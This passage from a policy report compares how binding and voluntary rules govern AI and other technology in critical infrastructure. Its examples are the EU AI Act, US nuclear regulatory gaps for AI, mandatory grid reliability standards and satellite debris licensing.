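The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical records, build in automatic logging and allow human oversight. The systems must also have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. For a large company, fines for breaking these rules can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

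Whether the Act covers a learned controller depends on the meaning of "safety component". The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could include a controller that sets the pressure in a gas network. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. A gas network cannot run without some form of pressure control, so on this narrower reading the Act covers an AI that raises a pressure alarm but not one that sets the pressure.

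For infrastructure, the provider also assesses its own compliance, with no outside body involved. The Act's incident rules may be more useful. A provider must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it. Over time, these reports could fill some of the gaps in the accident record.

Most of these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover, partly because the technical standards detailing the duties were late. Most systems already in use on the starting date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, which matters in an industry that keeps equipment for decades.

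The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include spacecraft. In June 2025, the European Commission proposed an EU Space Act with common rules on safety, resilience and environmental sustainability. It would apply to European operators and to foreign ones that serve the EU market. It would also require spacecraft operators to subscribe to a collision-avoidance service, which would turn part of guideline B.4 into law. Cyprus, which led negotiations among EU governments in early 2026, told the Legal Subcommittee in April that it had drafted a compromise text.

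### Eight possible gaps in US nuclear rules

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues binding regulations and licence conditions. Its non-binding regulatory guides describe ways of meeting these requirements that the NRC accepts, but an applicant may propose another.

In 2023 the NRC began checking whether this framework could handle AI, which its web page now calls "super intelligence" or "SI". The assessment, published in October 2024, examined the regulations and more than 500 guides. According to the NRC, it found the framework generally sufficient, though some areas may need clarification. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that the contractor, Southwest Research Institute, found possible gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. The examples below are illustrative and do not come from the NRC.

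| Possible gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | A guide assumes that a person closes a valve, so it does not cover software that closes it |
| Special computations | A neural network replaces a calculation that reviewers know how to check |
| Testing before and during first operation | Start-up tests cover the pumps but not the model that controls them |
| Habitability during autonomous operation | Rules for control-room air assume that people work there |
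| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | A yearly test misses a model that loses accuracy within months |
| Software for critical applications | Reviewers expect to trace code back to written requirements |
| Radiation safety support | An AI estimates workers' doses in place of an established method |
| Other matters, including training and human factors | Operators have not practised taking over from the AI |

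The rules can be generally sufficient even though 71 guides have possible gaps. A broad rule that a protection system must work reliably applies to any technology. The gaps are mostly in the instructions for showing that a system works reliably, which is the hard part for a learned component.

An NRC working group considered nine ways to respond. It preferred various kinds of guidance to new regulations, given the known uses of AI in the nuclear industry and how mature they are. The four less desirable options also included making no change and relying on AI standards from professional societies, which do not readily address the gaps. Dennis notes that without guidance, applicants and NRC reviewers have difficulty judging whether an application is complete.

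### The grid's change from voluntary to mandatory standards

North America's power grid is an example of voluntary rules becoming binding. Utilities founded NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout that affected about 30 million people. NERC wrote reliability standards, but it relied on peer pressure and could not fine utilities that ignored them.

The investigation of the 2003 blackout found that organisations involved had broken several of these standards. Its first recommendation was to make them mandatory, with penalties. Congress authorised this in 2005, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved 83 standards, which took effect in June 2007. Penalties could reach $1 million a day for each violation. In 2009, Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

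Since then, no blackout on the scale of 2003 has hit the United States or Canada, but that alone is little evidence that the new rules work. The two largest earlier blackouts were 38 years apart. If such events happened independently, once every 38 years on average, the chance of none in the 19 years since 2007 would be e^(−19/38), or about 61 per cent, even if the rules had no effect.

After cold weather shut down many generators in Texas and the Southwest in 2011, FERC and NERC recommended protecting plants from freezing, but left most of that work voluntary. Many owners did too little. In February 2021, a colder storm left more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses without power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to it. NERC's first mandatory standards for cold-weather preparation took effect in 2023. The owners had known about the danger for a decade, so better advice alone would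 probably not have been enough.

Mandatory standards can apply to AI without mentioning it. One NERC standard prohibits area control error from staying beyond a set limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes, whether the controller is a human operator, a conventional program or a neural network. FERC and NERC can enforce it without understanding how the network works. But they learn of a breach only after it happens, so such a rule cannot show in advance that a controller is safe in a rare emergency.

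### How debris guidelines entered satellite licences

Space debris rules changed more gradually. In 2002 the main space agencies agreed on guidelines that included removing satellites from crowded low orbits within 25 years of the end of their missions. COPUOS adopted its own, more general guidelines in 2007. Neither set was binding, but national regulators began writing similar requirements into licences. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules on debris plans in 2004, and France passed a space law in 2008 that gave such requirements legal force.

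Compliance was poor for a long time. ESA reported in 2020 that during the previous decade, only 15 to 30 per cent of satellites that would not leave low orbit naturally within the time limit had tried to comply, and in most years only 5 to 20 per cent had succeeded. In geostationary orbit, where satellites stay above one point on the equator, 85 to 100 per cent tried to move out of the way and 60 to 90 per cent succeeded.

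The same guidelines produced very different results in geostationary and low orbit. Operators in geostationary orbit had a commercial interest in keeping their valuable positions clear, and moving a satellite out of the way takes only about as much fuel as three months of normal operation. In low orbit, the benefit went mostly to other operators. Voluntary rules seem to work best when following them takes few resources and benefits the operator.

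The share of rocket bodies leaving low orbit within 25 years has since risen to about 90 per cent, according to ESA's 2025 report. Licensing probably contributed, but so did better rockets and the choice of lower orbits, where air resistance brings objects down without any effort by the operator. The figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

Licences also made enforcement possible. In 2023 the FCC fined DISH, a satellite television company, $150,000 for leaving a retired satellite only 122 kilometres above its operating orbit instead of the promised 300. This was the FCC's first fine over debris, nearly two decades after it adopted the rules. The amount was trivial for a company with annual revenue of more than $16 billion, but the FCC can also delay or refuse a company's next licence.

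### Speed, consensus and equal burdens

Supporters of soft law argue that it is faster to write, easier to agree on and easier to change. For example, agencies from seven countries agreed on the December 2025 principles while the technology was still changing, and none needed a vote in parliament. Operators can try the principles and report what fails before anyone makes them compulsory. A binding rule written in 2020 might have covered small predictive models thoroughly but ignored agents built on language models.

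How quickly principles and rules are adopted depends at least as much on who has to agree to them as on whether they are binding. The UN's voluntary guidelines on space sustainability took more than a decade, but the UN adopted a non-binding declaration of space principles in 1963 and turned much of it into the Outer Space Treaty within four years. In 2022, the FCC shortened its deadline for deorbiting satellites from 25 years to five without waiting for an international consensus.

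Consensus is valuable because states that will not accept a treaty may still follow guidelines they helped to write. China submitted a report on its voluntary use of the 2019 guidelines to the June 2026 session, and Malaysia told the Legal Subcommittee that its licensing system keeps national activities in line with the guidelines. But consensus also weakens the content, and Martinez observes that COPUOS has to water down its texts as its membership grows.

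The best argument for binding rules is that they impose the same burden on competitors. Suppose each of 100 satellite operators can remove a dead satellite for $1 million, and each abandoned satellite causes an expected $3 million of damage, spread evenly across the operators. An operator that abandons its satellite saves $1 million and bears only $30,000 of the damage. If all 100 abandon their satellites, each saves $1 million but bears $3 million of damage. A rule that binds all the operators would therefore leave each of them better off, even though none gains by removing its satellite on its own.

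The same reasoning applies to testing a learned grid controller. A utility that pays for a thorough test also protects its neighbours, but one that skips the test can offer cheaper power. Binding rules can also protect the public by giving injured customers a right to compensation. Voluntary principles give no such right, though a court may use them to judge whether the utility was careless.

Binding rules can also do harm. A rule that specifies one test may encourage companies to pass it and stop looking for other faults, and expensive requirements may keep old equipment in service when a well-protected AI would be safer. These risks are good reasons to make the details easy to revise, but weaker reasons to leave basic protections voluntary, since the need for an independent shutdown system does not change with each new kind of model.

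### Rules that nobody can apply

Inspectors could measure compliance with the grid and debris rules, but they often cannot do so with rules for AI. They can measure the distance between a tree and a power line, and calculate how long a satellite will stay in orbit. There is no equally accepted way to measure whether a neural network is robust enough to control a power station. If a law requires "appropriate" robustness and each company chooses its own test, the law may add paperwork without excluding any unsafe system.

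Postponing the EU's high-risk duties until more standards exist avoids some of this problem, but leaves plants without those duties in the meantime. Lawmakers could also make binding the requirements that inspectors can already check. For example, they could require a plant to keep a shutdown system with its own sensors, limit which commands an AI may send, and report every blocked command and human intervention. None of these rules requires an estimate of the AI's failure probability. They would limit the harm the AI can do and produce the records needed for better rules, though they would not show that the AI is safe.

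Even simple rules need a capable regulator. In an opinion piece for Fierce Network, the communications analyst Stephen Saunders warns that the proposed 2027 US budget would cut the NRC's funding by about 8 per cent and remove nearly 200 posts. The NRC oversees 94 commercial reactors and expects applications for new designs. Saunders infers that the cuts are meant to weaken the regulator's independence, while the administration says the NRC has been too averse to risk. Losing the few staff who can examine a neural network would matter more than the total number of posts cut.

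International bodies have a similar shortage. According to Martinez, the UN space office is struggling to update the register of space objects that states need to comply with existing treaties. To seek compensation for a collision, a claimant must first know which state launched the other satellite.
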